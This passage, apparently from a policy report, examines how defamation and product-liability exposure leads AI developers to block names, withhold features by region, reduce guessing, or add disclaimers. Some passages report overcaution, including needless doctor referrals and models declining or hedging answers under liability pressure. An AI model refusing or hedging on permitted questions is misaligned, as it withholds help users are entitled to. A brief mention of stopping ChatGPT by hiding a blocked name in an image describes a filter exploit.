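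The lawsuit almost certainly caused the settlement, but the evidence that the chatbot's answers improved is poor. Both sides had an interest in describing the result as a success, and they did not explain what Meta had changed or how it had measured the improvement. The statement also treats accuracy and political bias as one problem, although a chatbot's answers could become more favorable to conservatives without becoming more accurate. Meta also had political reasons to make such a deal, since President Trump had ordered federal agencies a month earlier not to buy AI systems with an ideological bias.

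After a complaint, Google corrected at least one answer, the overview about the Munich publisher. This helped users more than a block would have, because it replaced a false statement with a true one, but it concerned only one company.

James Keene alleges that false claims about him kept appearing in Google's overviews after he complained. According to Bot Mutiny, an overview in June 2026 allegedly placed him in a North Carolina prison, and another in July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". Google may have done nothing, or it may have corrected individual answers while its system kept generating new false ones. Either way, it does not seem to have taken the easy step of blocking overviews about him, even after he sued.

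None of these companies has announced that a complaint led it to start checking answers against sources. The Munich court and Keene's complaint both describe errors that such a check could have caught. Some developers may have added checks without linking them to any complaint.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Families suing Character.AI accuse it of releasing a "reckless" and "negligent" product whose chatbots harmed their children, according to Futurism. The lawsuits are not about false statements. One case concerns Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day his family sued in October 2024, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots.

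A year later, on 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would withdraw its main feature, open-ended chat, from all users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day. They would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

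Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thinks the timing suggests that lawyers were involved. But the timing fits regulatory pressure at least as well, because the Setzer family had sued a year earlier, while the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into how chatbots affect children was under way when the company announced the ban. The company withdrew the feature blamed by the families from the group of users they were suing over, which is better evidence than the timing that the lawsuits influenced the decision. Lawsuits and regulators probably both contributed.

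The company also said that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which suggests why it withdrew the feature instead of improving it. In the economic model, a developer withdraws a feature when the harm that remains after reasonable precautions would still cost it more than the feature earns. Checking sources can remove many false statements, but it can't show whether a friendly conversation is making a child dependent on a chatbot. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the features that create dependence remain for adults. A developer can therefore withdraw a feature from the users most likely to sue and leave its design unchanged for everyone else.

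The company still filed for bankruptcy after the ban, on 12 October 2026. In a court application, it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Stopping a harmful activity does not end claims over past harm, as manufacturers of small aircraft also found. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) emphasizes how much cash the company was losing, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports that the company blamed high development costs. The bankruptcy therefore should not be counted as a withdrawal caused by liability alone.

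The company had more than $50m of debt and an offer of $20m from Disney. If it raises no more than that, families who win their cases may recover only part of what it owes them. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform unless someone made an offer that allowed it to continue. Three days after the filing, the attorneys general of 40 jurisdictions asked the court to protect children in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

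### Why developers usually start with a narrow block

A developer can add a name or a search phrase to a filter without retraining its model, which makes it easier to meet a deadline like Hood's. Filtering also loses the developer very little revenue. Techdirt says name filters may be the "least costly way" for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, though it doubts that the companies can keep adding names forever.

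A block is also much easier to demonstrate to a court than an improvement. To show that a filter stops a name, a lawyer can point to the rule and type the name into the chatbot. An improved model only makes the false statement less likely. To show with 95% confidence that the statement now appears in fewer than one answer in 10,000, the developer would have to generate about 30,000 answers, none of which contained it. A statement that appears once in 10,000 answers has a 5% chance of never appearing in that many. The developer would also have to repeat the test after each major update, and the complainant could argue that the developer had asked the wrong questions.

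However, a narrow block may leave much of the problem in place. OpenAI's filter did not cover its programming interface, and Google's missed other wordings of the same question. A block can also affect people unconnected to the complaint. While ChatGPT refused to produce the name David Mayer, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort a class list. Each blocked name also gives strangers another way to interrupt the system. Ars Technica describes how the engineer Riley Goodside showed that hiding the name in an image could stop a conversation.

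### Changes that leave no record

Public cases probably exaggerate how often developers respond with blocks instead of better answers. Journalists and users notice a block because it produces an error message or removes an answer that used to appear. If OpenAI had instead corrected what ChatGPT said about Hood, users would have received an accurate answer and had nothing to report. Developers also update their systems so often that even a measured improvement would be hard to trace to one complaint.

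A list of known blocks can also make legal threats look less important than they are. Suppose 5,000 people complain to a developer in a year without threatening to sue, and it blocks answers about them in 1% of cases. Another 40 people threaten to sue, and it blocks answers about them in half of cases. A legal threat then makes a block 50 times as likely, yet 50 of the 70 blocks involve no threat. Measuring the effect of lawsuits would also require data on the complaints that changed nothing, which companies do not publish.

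Features that never launch are even harder to count. A developer might build a tool that summarizes people's court records, then cancel it after consulting its lawyers. Liability would then have caused a complete withdrawal that users never knew about.

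## Do developers keep features out of places where they could be sued?

A developer can also respond to a legal threat by switching a feature off in one country or state. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple have kept AI features out of parts of Europe for weeks or months, but they mostly cited data protection and platform regulation. The clearest examples of companies withholding features to avoid private lawsuits come from Illinois and involve face recognition.

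### When it pays to leave one territory

A developer gains financially by leaving a territory when it expects legal costs there to exceed its local profit and it can block users at low cost. It can instead improve the product, either there or everywhere. The choice depends partly on the territory's size, because some costs of a separate version stay the same however few people use it.

This example uses the feature that earns $1.0m a year and causes $1.0m of harm, or $0.2m if the developer spends $0.3m on verification. Revenue, harm and the basic cost of verification are proportional to the number of users. One territory raises its liability ratio to 1.5. Running a separate, verified version there costs an extra $30,000 a year, while blocking users costs almost nothing. The table shows the developer's yearly profit in the territory.

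| Territory's share of users | Leave unverified | Verify there only | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −$20,000 | −$14,000 | $0 |
| 40% | −$200,000 | $130,000 | $0 |

Under the same law, the developer withdraws the feature from the small territory and improves it in the large one. The law can also lead the developer to improve the feature elsewhere. If the liability ratio in the rest of the world is 0.35, verification there costs the developer $12,000 a year more than it saves. But using a single verified version for everyone saves the $30,000, so the developer verifies everywhere.

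A geographic block works best when the people who might sue are local users, such as patients who follow bad medical advice. It works poorly against defamation claims. If a chatbot is unavailable in Illinois but tells readers in Ohio that a Chicago teacher is a criminal, she can still sue. The developer would protect itself better by filtering her name everywhere.

### Sellers that cannot treat each state differently

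Some companies have to sell the same product everywhere. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) studies American drug makers, which sell each drug at one national price with one set of warnings. Local doctors share the liability for injuries.

Suppose a drug costs $5 to make and causes $10 of harm on average, and the manufacturer and the doctor are each liable for half of that harm. With competition, the price is $10, which covers production and the manufacturer's half. The doctor also expects to pay $5 in liability, so using the drug costs her $15, which is also its total cost to society.

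One small state then makes the manufacturer pay for 80% of the harm. The national price hardly changes, but the doctor's liability falls to $2. The drug now costs her $12, so she prescribes more of it, although it is no safer. If every state made the same change, the price would rise to $13 and her total cost would stay at $15.

Helland and colleagues tested this with insurance claims from 1997 to 2007. They classed states without a cap on punitive damages as having high manufacturer liability. Doctors in those states wrote 2.3% more prescriptions per visit than doctors in other states. The difference was 7.4% where doctors' own liability for pain and suffering was uncapped, but where it was capped, doctors in the high-liability states wrote 5.2% fewer prescriptions. These are raw averages, but the results were similar after adjusting for other factors. The journal version (Helland, Lakdawalla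 and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern. In its simplest form, the model predicts no difference where doctors' liability is capped, so the lower prescribing there suggests that the states also differed in other ways.

The model leaves out decisions to launch or withdraw a product, and its drug makers can add warnings but cannot make a drug safer. A chatbot developer has more choice, because it can usually tell roughly where a user is and treat each state differently. The results apply better to a developer that supplies one AI system to many local operators. If a small state moved liability from its hospitals to the developer, the hospitals might check the system's advice less while the developer changed nothing.

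### Late launches in Europe

Companies have repeatedly launched AI features later in Europe than in the United States. The table lists some of the best-known cases, with the reason the company or a regulator gave at the time.

| Feature | Where it was missing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy, for four weeks from 31 March 2023 | Data protection: an order from the Italian authority |
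| Bard, Google's chatbot | European Union, until July 2023 | Data protection: questions from the Irish authority |
| Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features | iPhones in the EU, until spring 2025 | Platform regulation: the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors |
| Meta AI, Meta's chatbot | European Union, until March 2025 | Data protection: an Irish request to delay training on Europeans' posts |
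| Meta's Llama models that can interpret images | European Union, from 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly data protection |
| ChatGPT Health | European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, at its launch in January 2026 | No specific reason |

None of the stated reasons concerns tort liability, but liability may still have played a part. A company that wants looser regulation has a reason to blame regulators. Apple, for example, was in dispute with the European Commission over the Digital Markets Act when it blamed the Act for the delay. Few developers, moreover, would announce that they expected their product to defame people.

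The order of the launches is better evidence. Most of these features appeared first in the United States, where juries can award punitive damages and lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. If fear of injury claims had decided the order, the United States would probably have come later. But it is also the companies' home and largest market, so liability may have mattered without outweighing the value of launching there.

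Google released Bard in the UK and the United States on the same day in March 2023, almost four months before releasing it in the EU. English defamation law is hard on defendants, who generally have to prove that a damaging statement is true. The UK had also kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit. The difference in timing probably had more to do with the Irish regulator, which had asked Google for an assessment of Bard's privacy risks and had not received it.

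OpenAI's reason for keeping ChatGPT Health out of some countries is less clear, since bad medical advice can lead to injury claims. But OpenAI excluded Switzerland and the UK, which the new European product liability directive does not cover. All the excluded countries have strict rules on health data and medical devices, so regulation is the more likely explanation.

### Italy's complaint about false statements

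Italy's order against ChatGPT partly concerned accuracy. European law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and the data protection authority objected that ChatGPT's information about people was sometimes wrong. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages.

OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April 2023 after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It also offered to delete inaccurate information about people on request, but told the regulator that it could not yet correct such errors. The regulator's pressure therefore led OpenAI to withdraw the service briefly and then offer to delete errors, much as Brian Hood's threat to sue led to a filter on his name.

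### Apps that disappeared after a privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law behind several of these delays, took effect in May 2018. Regulators can fine a company up to €20m or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger. People can also sue for compensation under it, so its effects reflect both regulation and liability.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so the losses included apps that people wanted.

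Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. These shares may be too low, because the survey reached only developers still in business. One respondent had removed several small apps to reduce the risk, citing the uncertain legal situation.

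The size of the effect is uncertain. The GDPR applies to any company that processes EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison. Google's own efforts to remove poor apps from its store might also explain some of the exits. But the survey gives direct evidence that legal costs can stop a finished product from launching, which outsiders can rarely observe for AI features.

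The apps that stayed became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. The law therefore seems to have improved some apps and driven others off the market. In Janßen and colleagues' theory, the existing apps that leave earn too little to pay for compliance. Free AI features that earn little would be in the same position if liability made them more expensive to run.

### Face recognition in Illinois

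The closest test of how private lawsuits affect developers is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of a person's face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that they can sue without showing actual harm.

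These sums can easily exceed what a feature earns. Suppose a free app earns $1 a year from each of 50,000 users in Illinois. If it scanned their faces without valid consent, it would earn $50,000 and owe at least $50m.

Several companies kept features or products out of Illinois. Google's Nest cameras can recognize familiar faces, but not in Illinois. Sony's Aibo robot dog also recognizes faces, and Sony did not sell it there. In 2018, Google released a feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings but withheld it in Illinois and Texas. Meta switched off some camera effects in both states in 2022.

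Texas, like Illinois, restricts the collection of face scans without consent, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. Google offered face recognition on Nest cameras in Texas, and the attorney general later sued over it. Google withheld the feature only in Illinois, where individuals can sue, so private lawsuits are the likely reason. The features missing from both states are weaker evidence that private lawsuits matter. Meta's change came three months after Texas sued the company, so public enforcement may have mattered just as much as private lawsuits.

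Companies could have asked for consent instead, and did for some features. Consent is hard to get with a doorbell camera, because the camera scans visitors who have never dealt with the manufacturer, just as a chatbot can defame people who have never used it.

Facebook, by contrast, shut down its face recognition system for photographs worldwide in 2021, after a judge approved its $650m settlement of an Illinois lawsuit over the system earlier that year. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation. The settlement probably contributed, but US regulators had also been investigating how Facebook handled personal data.

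Companies can still withhold features after a state lowers damages. In August 2024, Illinois limited each person to one award from a company, however often it had scanned their face. When Amazon introduced face recognition for its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. An award of $1,000 per visitor may still be far more than the feature earns.

Developers have less reason to leave a state over false statements than over face scanning. A defamation plaintiff usually has to prove falsehood and fault, and often a loss, whereas a missing consent form can be enough for a face-scanning claim in Illinois. Blocking a face-scanning feature in Illinois also stops the scanning there, but blocking a chatbot there would not stop readers elsewhere from seeing false statements about Illinois residents. No developer seems to have withdrawn a chatbot from a US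 state because of defamation suits.

### AI Overviews in Germany

The Munich injunction may have given Google a reason to leave a much larger market. Techdirt suggested that Google might do so and quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who warned that liability might make many uses of AI agents unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors. In *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), Tech Times instead expected Google and its competitors to add safeguards and citations and give more cautious answers.

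There is no public sign that Google has limited AI Overviews in Germany since the ruling. Even the disputed search produced a new overview with different text, according to the judgment of LG München I. Google was extending its AI search features across Europe when the ruling came, according to Tech Times.

Withdrawing AI Overviews from Germany might not have satisfied the court. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google had asked the court to limit any injunction to Germany. The court refused because European rules on jurisdiction require other member states to recognize its decision. If Google switched off AI Overviews in Germany but repeated the accusations to a reader in Austria, it could still face a fine. Blocking overviews about the publisher across Europe would be safer and cost far less.

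Google's decision to stay is weak evidence that liability will never make it withdraw AI Overviews, because the injunction concerns only two companies. A rule that exposed Google to thousands of similar claims would give it a much stronger reason to leave. Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on such a rule. He cites decisions in Frankfurt and Hamburg from September 2025 and one in Hamm from May 2026, which rest on different areas of law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so a ruling for the whole country may follow.

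Google launched AI Mode, its chatbot-style search feature, in Germany in October 2025, within weeks of the Frankfurt and Hamburg decisions. Google had probably planned the launch long before, but the decisions did not stop the launch.

### The directive that applies from December 2026

No developer seems to have announced that it will restrict a feature because of the European product liability directive. One reason may be that the directive does not cover damaged reputations or purely financial losses.

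Developers may also be waiting to see whether courts treat a chatbot's answer as part of a product. If they left Europe before then, they would give up revenue they are sure of to avoid a cost they might never face. They can block European users within a day if the first judgments go against developers, though they would still owe compensation for injuries that had already happened.

Liability rules could become broader. In the European Parliament's debate in October 2026, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a law that would also cover AI testing and development, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework, but for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own rather than for false statements.

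If the directive leads developers to restrict features by location, they are most likely to withhold health features, because the people those features might injure are mostly their users. A feature offered in Switzerland and the UK but withheld throughout the EU would be some evidence of this effect, though the cause might instead be the AI Act or another EU regulation that does not apply in those two countries.

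## Are AI systems becoming more accurate or more guarded, and is liability the reason?

Leading AI models answer far more factual questions correctly than they did a year ago. Not all of them have become more guarded, and developers that face much the same law have made very different choices about how their models respond to questions they can't answer correctly.

### How often models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models on 6,000 questions about business, health, law, software, science and the humanities (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has one short answer, such as the energy content of a ton of coal coke. The models could not search the web and were instructed to answer only if they were confident. A grading model marked each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

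Accuracy on this test is the share of all questions that a model gets right. A second measure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, covers only the remaining questions:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This is a guessing rate, because it measures the share of questions a model gets wrong, rather than declines, among those it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its guessing rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, its guessing rate rises to 67%, although it still gives only 20 wrong answers.

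No model tested in Jackson and colleagues' 2025 paper got more than 39% of the questions right. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now gets 79% right, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models' tendency to guess has changed much less consistently than their accuracy.

| Developer | Guessing rate, late 2025 | Guessing rate, autumn 2026 |
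|---|---|---|
| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| OpenAI | 81% (GPT-5) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 48% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The earlier figures for Google and Anthropic come from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The later ones come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for OpenAI, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The questions changed in between, so small differences between the columns mean little, but Google's fall is far too large for the new questions to explain.

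A low guessing rate does not always make a model more useful. Fable 5.2 has a guessing rate of about 57% and an overall score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions), which means it gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A model with 60 right answers and a guessing rate of 4% would give fewer than two wrong ones. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

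### Same law, different choices

All three developers are American companies that sell their models in many of the same countries, so liability law alone can't explain why Google's model guesses so much less than the others. It doesn't explain the timing of OpenAI's changes either. The guessing rate of OpenAI's models rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol while lawsuits against AI developers were increasing. It then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra's accuracy was also four percentage points higher, so OpenAI reduced guessing without sacrificing correct answers.

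Google has more reason than most developers to worry about false statements, since Starbuck and Keene have sued it and it lost in Munich. But its guessing rate had already fallen by 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and that model came out months before the Munich ruling. Fear of defamation suits would also give a developer little reason to make its model decline questions about coal.

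The test is also weak evidence against liability being the reason. It measures a model without web search or the filters a developer may add around it, and those filters are where a response to a lawsuit is most likely to appear. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name, for example, left the model itself unchanged.

### Fewer disclaimers, many referrals

Newer AI models give fewer medical disclaimers even though lawsuits have increased, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers were responding to the lawsuits by hedging. In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released since 2022 for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to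 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

These averages are rough. The 2022 figure comes from one OpenAI model, and one Google model with a rate of 57.2% accounts for most of the 2024 figure. But disclaimers also became rarer among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-4.5.

The figures for medical images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the rates they give for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

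Legal risk doesn't explain well which answers carried disclaimers, either. Across all the models, 12.6% of answers about mental health had one, compared with 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a false statement can easily injure somebody. The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, so they could not count the standing warning that a chatbot may display below its answers. Some developers may now rely on that warning instead.

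Models still often referred patients to professionals. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) sent 227 questions from patients to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Sharma and colleagues had not counted such advice as a disclaimer. This definition affects how cautious a model appears. xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in their study, but 89% of its answers to Reis's questions included explicit or urgent advice to see a doctor.

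A referral may protect a developer better than a disclaimer. The Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care, and a developer could defend against such a claim more easily if its system had told the user to see a doctor. Reis takes the many disclaimers and referrals as a sign that developers know about this legal risk. But a careful doctor would give much the same advice online, so referrals would probably be common even without lawsuits.

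Some referrals are probably needless. A doctor and a psychologist judged that 77 of the 227 patients could start by looking after themselves or waiting, yet three of the four models usually told even those patients to see a doctor. No comparable study seems to track needless refusals from year to year.

A developer can also change its written rules without changing its answers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar people from using its services for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. After reports that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, OpenAI said that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. It launched ChatGPT Health less than three months later. The rule may help OpenAI argue that a user's reliance was unreasonable, but it doesn't make answers more accurate.

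### Errors in AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches on Google's public search engine. They used a server in the United States and ran the searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, shortly before the Munich ruling. Google showed an AI overview for 13.7% of the searches. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with the pages Google cited.

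The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%. For a further 1.4%, the pages conflicted with each other. The average overview contained 13 claims, so about one claim was contradicted for every three overviews. Some of those claims may have been true, since a cited page can be wrong.

Google showed AI overviews for 26.6% of health searches but only 7.5% of political ones. Fear of bad publicity or political trouble fits this pattern better than fear of lawsuits, although the sample included only 278 health searches. Fear of lawsuits would probably make Google more cautious about health, where bad advice can injure users, than about politics, since American politicians must prove actual malice to win a defamation suit. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google has also played down the warnings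 under its health overviews.

The Munich court held that Google could have compared its overview with the linked pages, and Xu and colleagues used another company's AI model to make that comparison. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Google could reply that it has to produce an overview within seconds, a deadline the researchers didn't have.

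### Competition, customers and publicity

Competition explains the fall in Google's guessing rate at least as well as liability does. Many developers want to lead Artificial Analysis' index. Accuracy on the Omniscience questions makes up 10% of a model's score, and avoiding guesses makes up another 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai and colleagues found that most other tests reward guessing.

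Even that 5% can determine which model ranks first. On its high setting, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of 11%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference was worth about two points on the index, and Carbon led Opus 5.5 by only one. Google also got good publicity from the low rate. In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) mentioned in the headline that the model was the least likely to hallucinate. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave lower hallucination as one of two reasons for that model's high score.

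However, the index does not force developers to reduce guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Carbon in November despite a guessing rate of 59%, because its strengths on other measures outweighed its guessing.

Customers may want both fewer errors and fewer disclaimers. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on medical images, models that made more accurate diagnoses tended to add fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). The researchers suggest that developers may care more about fluent conversation than about warnings. Customer demand can therefore explain why accuracy rose while disclaimers disappeared, a pattern that is hard to attribute to liability alone.

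The effects of regulation and publicity are hard to separate from those of liability. A chatbot that diagnoses patients without referring them to a doctor looks more like a medical device, so health regulation also encourages referrals. Publicity alone seems to have led Google to remove two AI overviews about liver tests.

Competition and customer demand probably explain most of the changes in how general-purpose models behave. But none of these studies looks separately at answers about named people and companies, where defamation law should have the most effect.

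### A comparison around a German ruling

Researchers could measure the effect of the Munich ruling of 28 May 2026 by comparing Germany with another country before and after it. They would run the same German-language searches in both countries and record how often an AI overview appeared, how often it hedged, and how many of its claims were true and how many were false. Subtracting the change in the other country from the change in Germany would remove the effect of events common to both, such as the release of a new model.

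This step is necessary because AI systems can change within weeks. In 2025, *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education* tested three AI systems on the same questions about ear tubes over 72 days. ChatGPT's agreement with medical guidelines fell by about 5.8 percentage points, while Google's two systems did not change significantly. Researchers who studied only ChatGPT might have attributed the decline to a court ruling issued during that period.

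Switzerland would be a better country for the comparison than Austria, because the Munich injunction also has effect in Austria. Switzerland is outside the EU, although a treaty makes many German judgments enforceable there too.

Google might also respond to a German ruling by changing its overviews everywhere, and both countries would then show the same change. The researchers should therefore include searches that rarely lead to lawsuits, such as those about recipes. If, just after the ruling, answers about named companies changed more than answers about recipes in both countries, liability would still be a likely cause.

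The study could be fairly small. Suppose the cited pages contradict 2.7% of claims in both countries, and a ruling halves that share in Germany. The researchers would need about 4,000 claims from each country in each period, or roughly 300 overviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the United States, Google showed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. At that rate, fewer than 500 questions would produce 300 overviews, though the researchers should use more because errors tend to occur together in the same overview.

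Researchers can no longer collect German overviews from before May 2026, which is the main difficulty. Xu and colleagues' data cover only the United States. An earlier study they cite measured how often overviews appeared in 243 countries, which could provide a baseline for whether overviews have become less frequent, but not for whether they contain fewer errors. Researchers could instead start collecting answers now and wait for the next important ruling, from the Munich appeal court or the Federal Court of Justice.

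| Change in German answers about named people and companies, relative to Switzerland | Response it would favour |
|---|---|
| Fewer false claims, with as many overviews and true claims as before | Better accuracy |
| Fewer overviews, or fewer true claims in each | Withdrawal or abstention |
| More qualifications and warnings, with as many false claims as before | Hedging |
| Changes only for people and companies that have complained | Individual blocks or corrections |
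| No change, and none relative to recipes in either country | No detectable effect of liability |

The last two results are the most likely after the Munich ruling, because the injunction is so narrow. A decision against Google by the Federal Court of Justice would be a much better test, since lower courts would probably follow it whenever an overview falsely accused somebody in Germany.

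## Which liability rules would favour verification over withdrawal?

A liability rule leads to better answers only if checking them is the developer's best option. Otherwise the developer will add a warning to unchecked answers, decline risky questions or withdraw the feature. We can compare the main proposals by how they change the cost of each choice.

The feature in the earlier example earns $0.4m a year and causes $1.0m of harm, or $0.2m if the developer spends $0.3m on verification. The developer could also decline the riskiest 80% of questions and verify nothing, an option that example left out. This would leave $0.08m of revenue and $0.04m of harm. The table gives the developer's yearly profit in millions of dollars, assuming that every victim with a valid claim recovers in full and nobody pays legal fees. Closing the feature earns nothing under any rule.

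| Rule | Leave unchecked | Verify | Decline most questions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning or an exemption defeats every claim | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Leave unchecked |
| Strict liability | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.04 | Decline |
| Strict liability, damages capped at 45% of the harm | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Decline |
| Strict liability, damages capped at 30% of the harm | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | Leave unchecked |
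| Negligence, where either verifying or declining counts as reasonable care | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Verify |
| Strict liability, with protection for developers that verify and pass a $0.05m audit | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Verify |

The numbers are invented, and some of the differences between options are small. Under negligence, verification is the best choice by only $20,000, so the developer would decline most questions if verification cost slightly more.

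Henderson and colleagues warn that developers will design their systems around whatever test the courts adopt. If a developer is liable for every false statement about a person, it may build a system that makes only positive statements about people, or says nothing about them. If plaintiffs have to prove recklessness, the developer has a reason not to investigate its system's errors. Under a negligence rule, it may spend its money on boilerplate warnings. Copyright law complicates the choice further, because a system that stays close to particular sources has a weaker defence under fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

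### Negligence and feasible checks

Ramakrishnan defends a negligence rule with the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user takes an overdose with the help of the model's answer, it may make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable". If it must pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified, its interests match the public's.

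For false statements, a court would ask which checks were feasible, what they cost and how many errors they would have caught. Henderson and colleagues propose a similar test for defamation. A developer would be liable for a false statement only if it had not used standard practices for reducing that risk, and plaintiffs would not have to prove the developer's state of mind. This would help public figures most, since they now have to prove actual malice. But the Supreme Court based that requirement on the First Amendment, so a legislature could not simply repeal it.

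Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, suggest judging the statement instead of the developer's procedures. Under their standard, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard becomes stricter as technology improves, so the leading developers would eventually need better checks than they use now. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the institutions that judge what is true. That danger seems smaller in defamation cases, where courts already decide whether statements are false.

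In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that relying on the courts would leave judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Ball also argues that negligence would amount to strict liability for models that anyone can download, because a developer can always add more safeguards to a model it runs itself. A court could avoid the second problem by asking which safeguards were feasible for that kind of model.

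Legal fees are a more serious problem for the test used here. If every remaining victim sued and each defence cost a third of the harm, the developer in the table would make about $0.03m by verifying and $0.07m by declining to answer, even if it won every case. Ramakrishnan accepts that litigation costs can discourage useful features under negligence too, and suggests that judges dismiss many weak claims early. Without early dismissal, a developer that checks its answers may still make less than if it had declined to answer.

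Negligence does have an advantage when the developer has few assets. Suppose the company behind the $1.0m feature has only $0.4m that a court could take. Under strict liability, it makes $0.6m without verification and $0.5m with it, so it doesn't verify. Under negligence, verification removes its liability, so it makes $0.7m with verification and chooses to verify.

### Malfunction as evidence of carelessness

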